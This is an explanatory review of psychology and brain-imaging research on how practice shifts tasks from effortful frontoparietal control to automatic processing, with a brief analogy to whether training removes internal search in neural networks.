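# How practice moves tasks from frontoparietal control to specialized automatic processing, and what it suggests about internal search in trained networks

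## What are controlled and automatic processing, and which brain regions support control?

Psychologists distinguish two ways of doing a task. Controlled processing is slow and effortful and can handle only a little at a time, but it can follow a new instruction immediately. Automatic processing is fast, needs little attention and is hard to suppress, but it takes practice to build. Most everyday skills start out controlled and become largely automatic. As they do, activity usually decreases in a set of frontal and parietal brain regions that take part in many kinds of new task, and more specialized circuits do more of the processing. Neuroscientists still disagree about what this decrease means. A similar shift may happen in artificial neural networks, where training can replace step-by-step computation with learned responses.

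A person at their first driving lesson, for example, has to think about the clutch, gear lever, mirrors and steering one after another, and stops talking at every junction. Ten years later, the same person changes gear in the middle of a sentence and may not remember doing it. Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) had novice and experienced drivers take manual or automatic cars through a downtown area that required frequent shifting, and tested how well they detected road signs. Novices in manual cars did significantly worse than novices in automatics, but among experienced drivers the type of gearbox made no difference to how well they detected signs.

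Practice doesn't switch off all attention. Charlton and Starkey (2011), in *Driving without awareness*, found that speed and lane position quickly became steadier with practice and that driving felt easier. In their later simulator study, *Driving on familiar roads* (2013), drivers came to rate driving as less mentally demanding and began to miss things in plain view, but became more sensitive to changes in the road features that help guide the vehicle.

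The common definitions go back to work that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in the 1970s. In *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982) describe automatic processes as parallel, so several can run at once. Controlled processing is serial, with one step following another, and short-term memory limits how much it can hold. They give handling a fork at dinner as an example of automatic processing, and keeping a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it as an example of control. They also think that almost no task is purely one or the other. A tennis player uses control to decide to aim for the far right corner, and well-learned movements then produce the shot. Driving is also only partly automatic, since choosing an exit takes control and staying in lane mostly doesn't.

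### The marks of automaticity

An automatic process is usually fast, takes little effort, holds up when the person does a second task, and is hard to stop. The gearbox experiment tests the response to a second task, since drivers would detect fewer signs if shifting still needed their attention. The Stroop task tests how hard a process is to stop. A person sees the word RED printed in green ink and has to name the ink. Good readers are slow at this because they can't help reading the word, while poor readers, as Schneider and colleagues note, suffer less interference. People still name the ink correctly, so effort can override the habit, but the conflict slows them down.

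Automatic processing is also often described as resistant to stress and drugs. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which low doses of alcohol had little effect on skilled drivers going forwards but made them significantly worse in reverse. They take this as a sign that alcohol mainly harms controlled processing. The result is consistent with that explanation, although reversing may simply be harder.

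All of these features come in degrees. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, treats speed, efficiency (how little attention a process needs) and control as gradual, and argues that they need not occur together. In this analysis, control includes both starting a process to meet a goal and stopping or changing it to meet one. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear intentionally but with almost no attention.

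The characteristics of automatic processing sometimes conflict. After someone has practiced looking for one letter enough, it seizes their attention whenever it appears, even when they don't want it to, and disrupts whatever else they are doing. The response is hard to stop, but it still uses capacity that other tasks need. Schneider and colleagues accepted that no single characteristic is both necessary and sufficient for a process to be automatic, and offered two rules instead. A process counts as automatic if it uses none of the general capacity that other tasks draw on, or if it takes up that capacity in response to a stimulus however hard the person tries to ignore the distraction.

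*Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* criticizes the traditional view on the grounds that few processes would count as automatic if they had to show every classical feature of automaticity at once. Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland abandoned the sharp division between controlled and automatic processing. Their neural-network simulations, in which learning gradually strengthens connections, could account for the major phenomena of automaticity with processing that varies by degree. Moors recommends specifying which features one means. This matters in brain imaging, where an experimenter who calls a task "automatic" may have measured only speed and accuracy.

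### Consistent and varied mapping

Repetition makes a task automatic only if what the person repeats stays the same. The letter-detection task in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) illustrates this most clearly. Before each trial, the person sees a few characters to look for, called the memory set. Then 20 displays follow in quick succession, and the person reports whether any member of the memory set appeared. Characters in the memory set are targets, and the others are distractors.

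In one version, every character was a consonant. The targets always came from one half of the alphabet, say B, C, D, F, G, H, J, K and L, and the distractors always came from Q, R, S, T, V, W, X, Y and Z. This is called consistent mapping because a given stimulus always calls for the same response. If a G appears, for example, the answer is "yes" in every session. A person who has learned the two groups hardly needs the memory set, because any letter from the first half of the alphabet must be a target.

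In varied mapping, all the letters come from a single pool and swap roles, so J can be a target on one trial and a distractor to be ignored on the next. The person can't rely on what they learned about J on the previous trial, so each time they have to hold the current memory set in mind and compare the letters against it. In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, consistent practice turned slow search into something close to automatic detection, but varied practice did not.

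Real skills mix the two. The brake pedal is always in the same place and a red light nearly always means stop, but the correct turn at a roundabout depends on where the driver is going. A consistent component of a skill can become automatic even if other components vary. Schneider and colleagues describe people who always had to attend to a given letter but whose correct response to it changed between trials. They learned more slowly than people whose responses never changed, but eventually detected the letter just as well.

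### Where the control regions lie

The two main parts of the frontoparietal control network are the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobes, and the parietal cortex in and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the upper back of the brain. The cingulate control regions, on the inner wall of each hemisphere, are the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial frontal cortex next to it. Researchers link them to monitoring conflict and errors. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, often becomes active along with the frontoparietal and cingulate regions. Names for the whole set vary. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* lists "task-positive network", "cognitive control network" and "multiple-demand system", among others.

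These regions are "domain-general", meaning they become active in demanding tasks of many kinds, whether the material is words, numbers or pictures. Other regions respond to only one kind of material, and the two types can sit within a centimetre or two of each other. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found patches specific to language in the left frontal lobe next to patches that many tasks engage. Because brains differ in their layout, averaging many people together can make adjacent regions look like one general region, and good evidence for domain-generality has to account for this.

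Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, dealt with it by drawing the borders of 180 areas per hemisphere separately for each of 449 people. They then compared three pairs of conditions:

- remembering which picture appeared two steps earlier, against spotting one fixed picture
- hard against easy reasoning about shapes and textures
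- mental arithmetic against listening to stories

In 27 areas, activity was higher in the first condition of all three pairs. Ten of these areas formed a core with especially strong activity, and their activity also rose and fell together most closely when people were at rest. When the researchers split the sample into two groups of 210, they found 24 of the 27 areas in one group and 25 in the other, so the result was fairly stable. People heard the arithmetic problems but saw the other tasks, so shared visual input can't explain the overlap. But arithmetic and stories differ in much more than difficulty, so that pair is the weakest of the three tests of demand.

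Other studies cover a wider range of tasks and materials. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports scans of 60 young adults during 12 parts of an intelligence test. The overlap between any two tasks' activity maps averaged 0.8, where 1 means identical, and never fell below 0.7. Some of that overlap presumably reflects what any test involves, such as taking in a problem and responding to it. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* reports that, in 15 people whose networks the researchers mapped individually, a heavier memory load in the same task raised frontoparietal activity whether the material was faces, letters, words or scenes.

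The cingulate's role is less clear. Assem and colleagues place one of their ten core areas on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, but most of what other researchers call the cingulo-opercular network, which includes medial frontal and insular regions, formed a separate cluster nearby. *Domain-general subregions of the medial prefrontal cortex contribute to recovery of language*, a study of stroke patients, reports a strip of activity from the dorsal anterior cingulate back to the supplementary motor area, with its peak above the cingulate, in the pre-supplementary motor area. Older studies with less precise maps may well have attributed some activity in neighboring regions to the anterior cingulate.

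A region can look domain-general even if different tasks use different neurons within it. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* describes the possibility that such a region contains several specialized groups of neurons. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern of activity for a rule depends on whether the rule concerns sounds or sights. So the term "domain-general" is safest as a description of where activity rises.

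### What brain scans measure

Most of the evidence on practice comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and positron emission tomography (PET), which measure neural activity indirectly. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, blood flow to the patch increases and brings more extra oxygen than they use. The surplus of oxygenated blood raises the fMRI signal a few seconds later. In PET, the person receives a mildly radioactive tracer, often water containing oxygen-15, and the scanner detects radiation from wherever the blood carries it. Each oxygen-15 image combines roughly a minute of data, so it can't separate one trial from the next.

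The fMRI signal tracks neural firing well where researchers have been able to check. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) reviews several such checks. In one, researchers varied the contrast of an image and found that the fMRI signal in human primary visual cortex was proportional to the firing rate of neurons in the same area in monkeys. Factors other than firing also contribute to the fMRI signal. These checks come mostly from visual cortex, where experimenters can drive neurons predictably with a picture. They can't do this in prefrontal cortex, so interpreting the fMRI signal there as neural firing relies partly on extrapolation.

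The fMRI signal has no absolute scale, as *Functional Imaging of Autonomic Regulation* explains, so researchers compare conditions. In a practice study, they might scan people searching for letters they have trained on for weeks and for letters they have never trained on, then subtract the practiced image from the novel one. The regions that remain were more active in the novel condition, but they may also have been active in the practiced one. Assem and colleagues found that even the easy versions of their memory and reasoning tasks activated nine of the ten core areas, compared with staring at a cross.

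Subtraction also doesn't show why activity differs. Practiced people answer faster and make fewer mistakes. Himmelberg and colleagues describe how fMRI responses add up approximately over time, so a region that works in the same way for half as long will produce a smaller signal. A drop in signal after practice could mean that control is no longer involved in the task, or that the same regions still do it with less total activity.

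Recent studies disagree about how reliably the fMRI signal tracks oxygen use. Samira Epp and colleagues measured both in about 40 healthy adults, and *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator of the brain's energy requirements* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) reported that they moved in opposite directions in around 40 percent of cases. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* reanalyzed the same data and found the oxygen estimates too noisy to tell whether the two measures matched at 77.2 percent of locations. Where classification was possible, increases in the fMRI signal mostly went with increases in oxygen use, while mismatches were much more common for decreases below baseline. This is fairly reassuring for practice studies in which a positive response shrinks, but less so for those in which the signal falls below its resting level.

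### The parallel question in machine learning

A program can compute an answer by search, generating options and comparing them against a goal, as a chess program does when it plays out thousands of continuations before each move. A neural network can instead use a learned heuristic, a direct mapping from situation to response stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training on a very large number of examples resembles consistent practice when similar inputs keep requiring similar outputs, so it may also replace computation at the time of use with stored responses. This matters for mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on some internal objective, because further training might remove the search or leave it in place. The analogy is limited because a driver who no longer thinks about the gears still has a frontoparietal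 network for the next unfamiliar task, whereas gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can alter any weight it trains, including the ones that carry out the search.

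## How does behavior change as a task becomes automatic?

### Searching for letters and digits

After enough consistent practice, giving people more to look for barely slows them down. Schneider and Shiffrin showed this in 1977 in experiments that Shiffrin and Schneider review in a companion paper. The task was the same 20-display search for members of a memory set, and half of the trials contained a target. The memory set and each display held one to four characters each, so checking every possible pair could take up to 16 comparisons per display.

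In the consistent version, people might always look for digits among consonants, while in the varied version all the characters came from one category. Larger memory sets and fuller displays made the varied version much harder but barely affected the consistent one. Even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

The researchers also measured reaction times to a single display. Schneider and colleagues summarize the results: with varied mapping, reaction time increased linearly with the size of the memory set, and twice as steeply when there was no target. We would expect this if people compare items one at a time and stop at a match, since they would find a target about halfway through on average. With consistent mapping, memory-set size had little effect and the number of characters displayed had none.

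Fisk and Schneider got similar results with words. People looked either for particular words or for any member of one to four categories. Schneider and colleagues report how much longer people took for each item added to the memory set:

| Task | Mapping | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Varied | 92 ms | 202 ms |
| Categories | Consistent | 2 ms | 10 ms |
| Particular words | Varied | 47 ms | 68 ms |
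| Particular words | Consistent | 19 ms | 19 ms |

The time added by each extra item nearly disappeared for categories but only shrank for particular words. Kristofferson also found a partial reduction, from 28 to 19 ms per item over 30 days of consistent practice. In varied practice, each extra item added 36.8 ms in the first five days and 36.0 ms in the last five. Shiffrin and Schneider found no change in the time per item between the second and twentieth weeks of varied training. People still got faster overall, which Schneider and colleagues attributed to the parts of the task that stayed consistent.

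Shiffrin and Schneider acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between digits and consonants. People already know that digits and letters are different categories, so the advantage might have come from that knowledge rather than from consistent practice. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new people on the consonants-only version, in which the two groups of letters weren't already familiar categories. Each memory set had four letters, and each display showed two letters for 200 ms.

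Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets that people detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. Shiffrin and Schneider then cut the display time to 120 ms, and after another 600 trials people were detecting about 82%. They estimated that people using controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 ms per display to do as well. The participants said they had rehearsed the memory set intensively for roughly the first 600 trials and then gradually stopped. The sample was only four people, but the change was large, and the participants' descriptions are consistent with their accuracy scores.

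### Doing two tasks at once

If a practiced task needs less attention, people should be able to add a second task with little loss in performance. Schneider and Fisk tested this with displays in which people searched one diagonal for a digit among digits (varied search) and the other for a letter among digits (consistent search). They told people to give all their attention to the varied search. Schneider and colleagues report that people could do both searches together with no noticeable loss on either. When both diagonals required varied search, performance dropped 10 to 15% on each, and extended training didn't remove the loss.

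A second experiment used tasks that had less in common. People held a string of digits in memory while judging whether each of 16 words was an animal, a body part, a fruit or a piece of furniture. At first they thought this was impossible. After consistent training, doing both tasks together lowered their performance on each by less than 2%. They couldn't combine the digit task with a varied category search without performing worse.

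Hill (2010) describes Schneider and Fisk's finding that this works only if people give priority to the varied task throughout training. The two targets in the diagonal experiment also never appeared at the same time. In a related experiment, two people who had trained for over eight hours still did 46% worse on words and 34% worse on digits when targets coincided. After another 1,000 trials, most of them with targets that coincided or nearly did, the loss for digits fell to 14%. So watching for a practiced target may hardly affect other work, even though noticing one still interrupts it.

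*The Role of Attentional Resources in Automatic Detection* (Hoffman and Nelson, 1981) suggests that even automatic detection uses attention. The study paired automatic detection with three other visual judgments, and people could improve on those only by getting worse at detection. When people focused on a part of the display away from the automatic target, the target stopped disrupting the other task, but they also detected it less often. Hoffman and Nelson concluded that automatic targets take up whatever attention other activities leave unused. This evidence suggests that practice greatly reduces the attention a task needs but may not eliminate it.

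Alcohol had a similarly uneven effect. Schneider and colleagues reported that at a blood alcohol level of 0.1%, detection fell by 2.2% in consistent search and 9.6% in varied search. This is better evidence than the comparison between driving forwards and in reverse because both conditions involved search, although varied search is still harder.

### The power law of practice

People improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists traditionally describe this with a power function:

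RT = a + bN^(-c)

RT is the response time and N is the number of practice trials. The constant a is the fastest time the person could reach, since seeing the stimulus and moving a finger always take some time. The constant b is the extra time they take on the first trial, and c sets how quickly that extra time shrinks. If a is 400 ms, b is 600 ms and c is 0.5, the person takes 1,000 ms on trial 1, 700 ms on trial 4, 550 ms on trial 16 and 460 ms on trial 100. Response time falls by 300 ms between trials 1 and 4, but by only 90 ms between trials 16 and 100.

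Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, notes that this kind of speed-up appears in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, and that theorists treated it as a law that any account of skill had to reproduce. Much of the support came from Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), who found that a power function fitted better than an exponential one, RT = a + be^(-rN), in all 15 experiments where they compared the two.

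In an exponential learning curve, each trial produces the same proportion of the improvement still possible. In a power curve, that proportion falls with practice, as if the person were becoming less able to learn.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains why the early result was misleading. Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged the data over people, and an average of exponential curves can look like a power curve. For example, two learners might both start 600 ms above their best possible time, with one closing the gap by 10% per trial and the other by 1%. At first their average gap shrinks by about 5.5% per trial. By trial 100 the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the average gap shrinks at the slow learner's rate of 1%. Learning seems to have slowed even though neither person's rate has changed. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites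 an extensive simulation study in which averaging exponential curves produced a power function.

When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each person and condition separately in 2000, the exponential function won in the majority of cases across 17 data sets. Evans and colleagues later analyzed the same experiments with a method that pools information across people without averaging their curves, and that allows for the fact that a more flexible function will fit almost anything better. They also let learning start slowly:

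RT = a + b(d + 1)/(d + e^(rN))

Here d is the delay, and if d is 0, this is the ordinary exponential function. If d is 20 and r is 0.1, about 92% of the possible improvement remains after 10 trials, 52% after 30 and 12% after 50. Improvement is slow, then fast, then slow again. Evans and colleagues also tested a delayed power function, but the delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the tasks.

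Some learning is more abrupt than any of these curves. Evans and colleagues describe alphabet arithmetic, in which a person decides whether an equation such as F + 9 = O is true by counting nine letters on from F. For some difficult problems, Rickard found a long period of slow answers and then a sudden drop in response time, apparently because the person had started to remember the answer. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which group averages followed a smooth power law but individual curves looked considerably different. The power law is therefore a poor guide to how an individual learns, though it summarizes group averages well. The article also warns that smooth curves often fit apparent jumps just as well, and that telling them apart takes a very large number of observations.

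### Why practice makes people faster

The simplest explanation is that people keep using the same method but get faster at it. Someone who solves F + 9 by counting through the alphabet at 200 ms a letter takes 1,800 ms to reach O. If practice halves the time per letter, they take 900 ms. Because they are still counting, F + 9 should still take longer than F + 2, and the improvement should carry over to letters they haven't practiced. A related possibility is that practice strengthens the connections between a stimulus and its response, as in Cohen and colleagues' neural-network model of the Stroop task.

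John Anderson's ACT theory, a computer model of human thought, instead proposes that practice rewrites the procedure. Beginners store the instructions as facts. General rules retrieve each instruction, hold it in working memory and carry it out, which is slow and leaves little working memory for anything else. With practice, a process called compilation builds these facts into the rules, so the person no longer has to recall them. For example, "recall the next letter and move to it" becomes "if counting on from F, move to G". Compilation also merges rules that regularly follow one another, so the task takes fewer steps. Two steps of counting can become "if counting on two from F, move to H".

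Soar, a problem-solving program developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, learns by chunking. When no rule settles what to do next, the program reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal. It might count through the alphabet to answer F + 9, or try out several moves in a puzzle and compare where they lead. Once it has a result, it traces which features of the original situation the result depended on. It then stores a new rule with those features as the conditions and the result as the action. If the same features appear again, the rule fires immediately, so there is no impasse and no search. In the F + 9 example, the color of the letters didn't affect the counting, so color isn't a condition of the new rule, and the rule also applies to letters of a different color.

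Chunking can also explain why improvement slows down. Small patterns recur often, so rules for them are useful almost immediately. Rules for larger patterns save more time on each use, but those patterns recur less often, so the later gains take longer. Neither chunking nor compilation has to delete the older rules. Soar can still search when none of its chunks covers a problem.

In Logan's instance theory, a task becomes automatic as people come to remember answers, without learning new rules. The theory assumes that paying attention to something stores a memory of it, that paying attention to it again retrieves whatever the person has associated with it, and that each encounter leaves a separate memory trace. Beginners work out the answer with a general method, which Logan calls the algorithm, and each time they store another trace of the problem and its answer. When the problem returns,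 the algorithm and the retrieval of every stored trace start together, and whichever finishes first determines the response. In Logan's example, children learning to add begin by counting and end up remembering that 4 + 3 is 7, although adults can still count if they want to.

To illustrate the race with made-up numbers, suppose the algorithm always takes 800 ms and each memory trace takes 4,000 ms on average to retrieve. Retrieval times follow an exponential distribution, so some are very short. A single trace takes longer than 800 ms with probability exp(-800/4,000) = exp(-0.2), or about 82%. The algorithm determines the response only if every trace is slower, which has probability exp(-0.2N) for N independent traces. Memory therefore determines the response with probability 1 - exp(-0.2N).

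| Stored traces | Memory wins | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 800 ms |
| 1 | 18% | 725 ms |
| 5 | 63% | 506 ms |
| 10 | 86% | 346 ms |
| 20 | 98% | 196 ms |

The average response time falls because having more traces makes it more likely that at least one will be quick, even though neither the individual traces nor the algorithm gets faster. After 20 traces, the algorithm still starts on every trial but determines only about 2% of responses.

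Logan ran simulations of the same kind with different distributions of finishing times. Averaged over all the versions, the algorithm won only 21% of races by the 16th presentation of an item and 16% by the 32nd. Power functions fitted the simulated times very closely. The difference between a slow algorithm and a fast one also shrank, from 97 ms on the first presentation to 15 ms on the 32nd. Logan points out that if the slow algorithm were searching a memory set of five items and the fast one a set of one, the added time per extra item would have fallen from about 24 ms to under 4 ms. Reaction times could therefore look as if people had stopped comparing items one by one, even though the comparison was still running on every trial and usually losing the race.

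Shiffrin and Schneider's participants needed thousands of trials, which is odd if 16 presentations are enough. Logan suggests several reasons. Arrays of letters may be hard to remember, and researchers usually plot improvement against sessions, which makes learning look slower when a session contains many different stimuli. Shiffrin and Schneider also set a demanding standard, calling the change complete only when extra items no longer impaired performance at all.

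Instance theory also gives a different reason why practiced tasks take little effort. Logan argues that beginners struggle because they lack knowledge, whereas in the traditional view they have too little attention. Once beginners have the knowledge, they can retrieve an answer and avoid the algorithm's difficulties, including its interference with other tasks.

The three explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for new material. If practice merely sped up the same general process, practice with some letters should help with others. Logan cites many studies in which people improved on the stimuli and rules they had trained with, but not on other stimuli or on new rules for the same stimuli. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants did worse than beginners after their targets and distractors swapped roles. These results are strong evidence against general speed-up as the whole explanation,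 although the overall gain in varied practice suggests that some parts of a task simply get faster.

Stored answers and compiled rules are harder to tell apart, because a rule that applies only to F + 9 behaves much like a memory of F + 9. Logan's instance theory does predict that the variability of response times should fall along a power curve with the same exponent as the average. Variability and average time do fall together, but Evans and colleagues can reproduce this without a race between memories, by assuming that random variation is proportional to the time a response takes. They also find that delayed exponential curves usually fit better than power curves, which is a problem for instance theory because the race leads to a power curve once memory dominates. The broader idea that people shift from calculating to remembering doesn't depend on that curve. Researchers have since applied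 instance theory to reading and typewriting, and *motor control for instance* extends it to reaching, standing and walking.

The algorithm may or may not keep running once people can answer from memory. In Logan's simulations it ran on every trial, but he also allowed that people might decide to trust their memory and stop using the algorithm. Evans and colleagues describe an alternative from Rickard in which each response comes from either calculation or memory, with the proportion of each changing over practice. A person who remembers that F + 9 is O will answer quickly whether or not they had also begun to count.

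## Does practice reduce activity in frontoparietal and cingulate regions?

In most of the brain-scanning experiments described here, activity in frontoparietal control regions fell as people practiced, sometimes in under two minutes, although in some training studies it stayed the same or rose. Results for the cingulate control regions are much less consistent.

### Finding verbs and tracing mazes

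Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994), in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, used PET to scan people as they saw a noun and said a verb that went with it, such as "hit" for "hammer". In the comparison condition, people repeated the noun. While the task was new, finding a verb activated four regions more than repeating the noun did: the anterior cingulate, the left prefrontal cortex, the back of the left temporal lobe and the right side of the cerebellum, a structure best known for coordinating movement.

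After less than 15 minutes of practice, activity fell significantly in all four regions. It rose in the cortex in and around the deep groove above each temporal lobe, and in a visual area on the inner surface of the left hemisphere. By then, cortical activity looked the same for finding a verb as for repeating a word.

These changes reversed when the researchers introduced a new list of nouns, so people had probably learned answers to particular nouns. Someone who has already said "hit" several times can remember it, as in Logan's instance theory, and no longer has to choose between "hit", "swing" and "pound". Tiredness or getting used to the scanner can't fully explain the changes, because a new list wouldn't undo either. People also hadn't become much better at finding verbs in general, or the new list would have been easy too.

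*Time Course of Activating Brain Areas in Generating Verbal Associations* describes a similar task, in which people gave a use for each word. Frontal areas became active about 170 ms after the word appeared, and brief practice reduced this activity. The activity returned when people had to give a new use for a practiced word, so familiarity with the word can't explain the whole reduction.

Maze tracing, a nonverbal task, produced a similar shift. In *Functional changes in brain activity during acquisition and practice of movement sequences*, 14 right-handed people traced a cut-out maze with their eyes closed during six one-minute scans. Activity fell in the right premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, and in the posterior parietal cortex and left cerebellum. It rose in the primary motor cortex and the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner wall of the frontal lobe that also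 helps produce movements.

Petersen, van Mier and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance*, considered verb generation and maze tracing together and proposed a "scaffolding-storage" framework, in which one set of regions, the scaffolding, handles the demands of an unfamiliar task. After practice, people rely on a different set, which may store the associations or abilities they have learned. Petersen and colleagues thought that the regions in both sets depended on the task. With practice, activity moved away from left frontal and anterior cingulate cortex in verb generation, and from right premotor and parietal cortex in maze tracing.

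Activity doesn't always move between regions with practice. *Functional anatomical correlates of controlled and automatic processing* reports a change in how efficiently the same regions worked as a task became automatic, with no sign of a shift within or between regions.

### Learning a rule in 90 seconds

The early PET studies don't show how much of the fall in activity comes from seeing the same material again. Brain responses can shrink because a stimulus is familiar, regardless of what the person has learned to do with it. Mohr, Wolfensteller and colleagues (2016) added a control group to address this in *Integration and segregation of large-scale brain networks during short-term task automatization*.

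Researchers scanned 70 people who learned to press a left or right button in response to four unfamiliar symbols. An instruction screen showed the symbols for 10 seconds, with two on the left and two on the right to indicate the correct button for each. The symbols then appeared one at a time until the person had responded correctly to each one eight times, which took about 90 seconds. Everyone did this 20 times, with new symbols each time, and the researchers compared the first third of each practice period with the last third.

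A control group of 67 people saw the same kinds of symbols with the same timing, but judged whether each symbol matched the one before it. The buttons for "same" and "different" swapped sides at random, and the screen showed the current arrangement on every trial. No symbol had a fixed response, so the mapping was varied for the controls and consistent for the learners.

Frontoparietal activity fell in the learners and stayed level in the controls (corrected p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the difference between groups). The dorsal attention network, which includes parietal and frontal regions that help people select what to look at, also became less active in the learners but not in the controls. Activity in the default mode network rose in both groups, but more in the learners. This network is usually more active when people aren't concentrating on an outside task, so the learners may have had more attention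 to spare for unrelated thoughts.

Neither familiarity with the symbols nor time since the start of a block can explain why frontoparietal activity fell only in the learners, since the controls also saw their symbols repeatedly over the same kind of block. The comparison isn't perfect, because the control task was harder. The controls took 839 ms to answer on average, against 581 ms for the learners, and had to update their memory on every trial. Mohr and colleagues chose the task because they expected this updating to keep working memory busy throughout. The experiment therefore shows that frontoparietal activity falls when people can learn fixed responses, but not that it would stay level in every task without fixed responses to learn.

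Mohr and colleagues think that people first hold the instructions in working memory and translate them into a button press on each trial, and that with practice the symbol triggers the response more directly. In the learners, activity in the frontoparietal network also became less correlated with activity in the dorsal attention network, which fits this explanation. Bassett and colleagues studied much longer practice of movement sequences and found that visual and motor networks became more independent of other networks.

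### The same regions in different tasks

If practice reduces activity in a single control network, the same regions should become less active whatever the task. Chein and Schneider (2005), in *Neuroimaging studies of practice-related change*, combined an fMRI experiment with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and argued that learning depends on a domain-general control network. According to Mohr and colleagues, whose own practice sessions were shorter, the results showed activity falling in parts of the frontoparietal network and rising in parts of the default mode network. Pooling many kinds of task helps identify domain-general regions because those that matter only for words or only for movements should tend not to appear in the combined results.

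In *The Brain's Learning and Control Architecture*, Chein and Schneider (2012) divided learning among three systems. A representation system learns associations, such as the one between "hammer" and "hit". A cognitive control network directs attention during newly learned behavior. A metacognitive system helps set up new routines, monitors how well they are going, and manages the switch from one to another. Chein and Schneider argue that practice changes each system differently, which could explain why activity falls in some regions and rises in others. Their account keeps the idea of scaffolding, but different tasks share much of it.

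Earlier experiments on following new instructions couldn't properly test whether people use the same brain regions to learn different kinds of task. *Task learning is subserved by a domain-general brain network* (Yeon, Larson and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Cole and colleagues, who made 64 tasks by combining four sensory judgments, four logical rules and four finger presses. In one task, a person might have to press with the left index finger if both of two words named green things, and in another, if only one did. New combinations activated frontal and parietal regions more than practiced ones. But all 64 tasks required the same kinds of mental operation, so they would probably have activated the same regions anyway.

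Yeon and colleagues instead scanned 45 people as they learned six tasks that other studies had linked to different parts of the brain:

- judging which way a striped pattern tilted
- judging one of several patterns after a cue to its likely position
- combining what they saw with a hint about the likely tilt
- answering quickly or carefully, as a cue instructed
- judging the tilt and then rating their confidence
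- typing a string of digits as fast as possible

People did each task for the first time in the scanner. Each task had three variants, each with two identical blocks of 30 trials. Across all the tasks, activity was lower in the second block than in the first in the inferior frontal gyrus (part of the lateral prefrontal cortex) and around the intraparietal sulcus, on both sides of the brain. The left cerebellum was also less active, and no region was significantly more active in the second block.

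To check that a few tasks weren't responsible for the result, the researchers located the five regions using five of the six tasks and tested those regions on the sixth, leaving out each task in turn. Activity was significantly lower in the second block in 29 of the 30 tests, all except the cerebellum in the task with hints about tilt.

The first five tasks all used striped patterns, so they were less varied than the list might suggest. But the shared patterns probably didn't cause the overlap, because digit typing showed it too. Yeon and colleagues set the statistical threshold for each task so that about half of the area in the five regions passed it. For digit typing, only 1.5% of the area outside those regions passed, the smallest share of any task. The clearest task-specific activity was in visual cortex while people learned to judge tilt.

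This experiment had no unpracticed control group, and the first block of each variant always came straight after the instructions. A steady drift in the signal or growing tiredness would produce a similar drop in every variant, but the drop in the four cortical regions was largest in the first variant and smallest in the third. Faster answers in the second block might also have lowered the signal.

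These results make a shared network more likely than separate scaffolding for every task. They don't rule out the earlier account, because verb generation and maze tracing differ more from each other than most of the six tasks do. Yeon and colleagues say that researchers still need to test language and several other kinds of task.

### Memorizing and responding

Different steps of a task can also change at different times. van Raalten, Ramsey and colleagues (2008), in *Practice Induces Function-Specific Changes in Brain Activity*, scanned 11 people during a memory task with two phases. In the encoding phase, people saw one or five consonants for 1.5 seconds and memorized them. In the response selection phase, which began 1.5 seconds later, a letter sometimes appeared, and people had to decide whether it belonged to the set.

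People completed eight runs of about five minutes each. In the first two, the letters changed on every trial. In the six practice runs that followed, the five-letter set stayed the same so people could learn it. The researchers used the first run to find seven regions active during encoding and 14 active during response selection. They compared each practice run with the second run. The table shows how many regions were significantly less active and whether people answered significantly faster.

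| Practice run | Quieter encoding regions (of 7) | Quieter response regions (of 14) | Faster answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | Yes |

Activity during encoding fell almost at once, including in the left prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex on both sides. This is unsurprising, because once people realize that the same five letters keep coming up, they hardly need to read them, let alone memorize them again. They still have to compare the test letter with the set and choose a button.

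The later fall in response selection is much less certain. Averaged over all 14 regions, activity during this phase didn't change significantly at any point. Of the table's 84 comparisons for the response regions, 13 were significant, and chance alone would produce about four. All 13 came in the last three runs, so some of the change is probably real, but an experiment with 11 people can't establish which regions changed.

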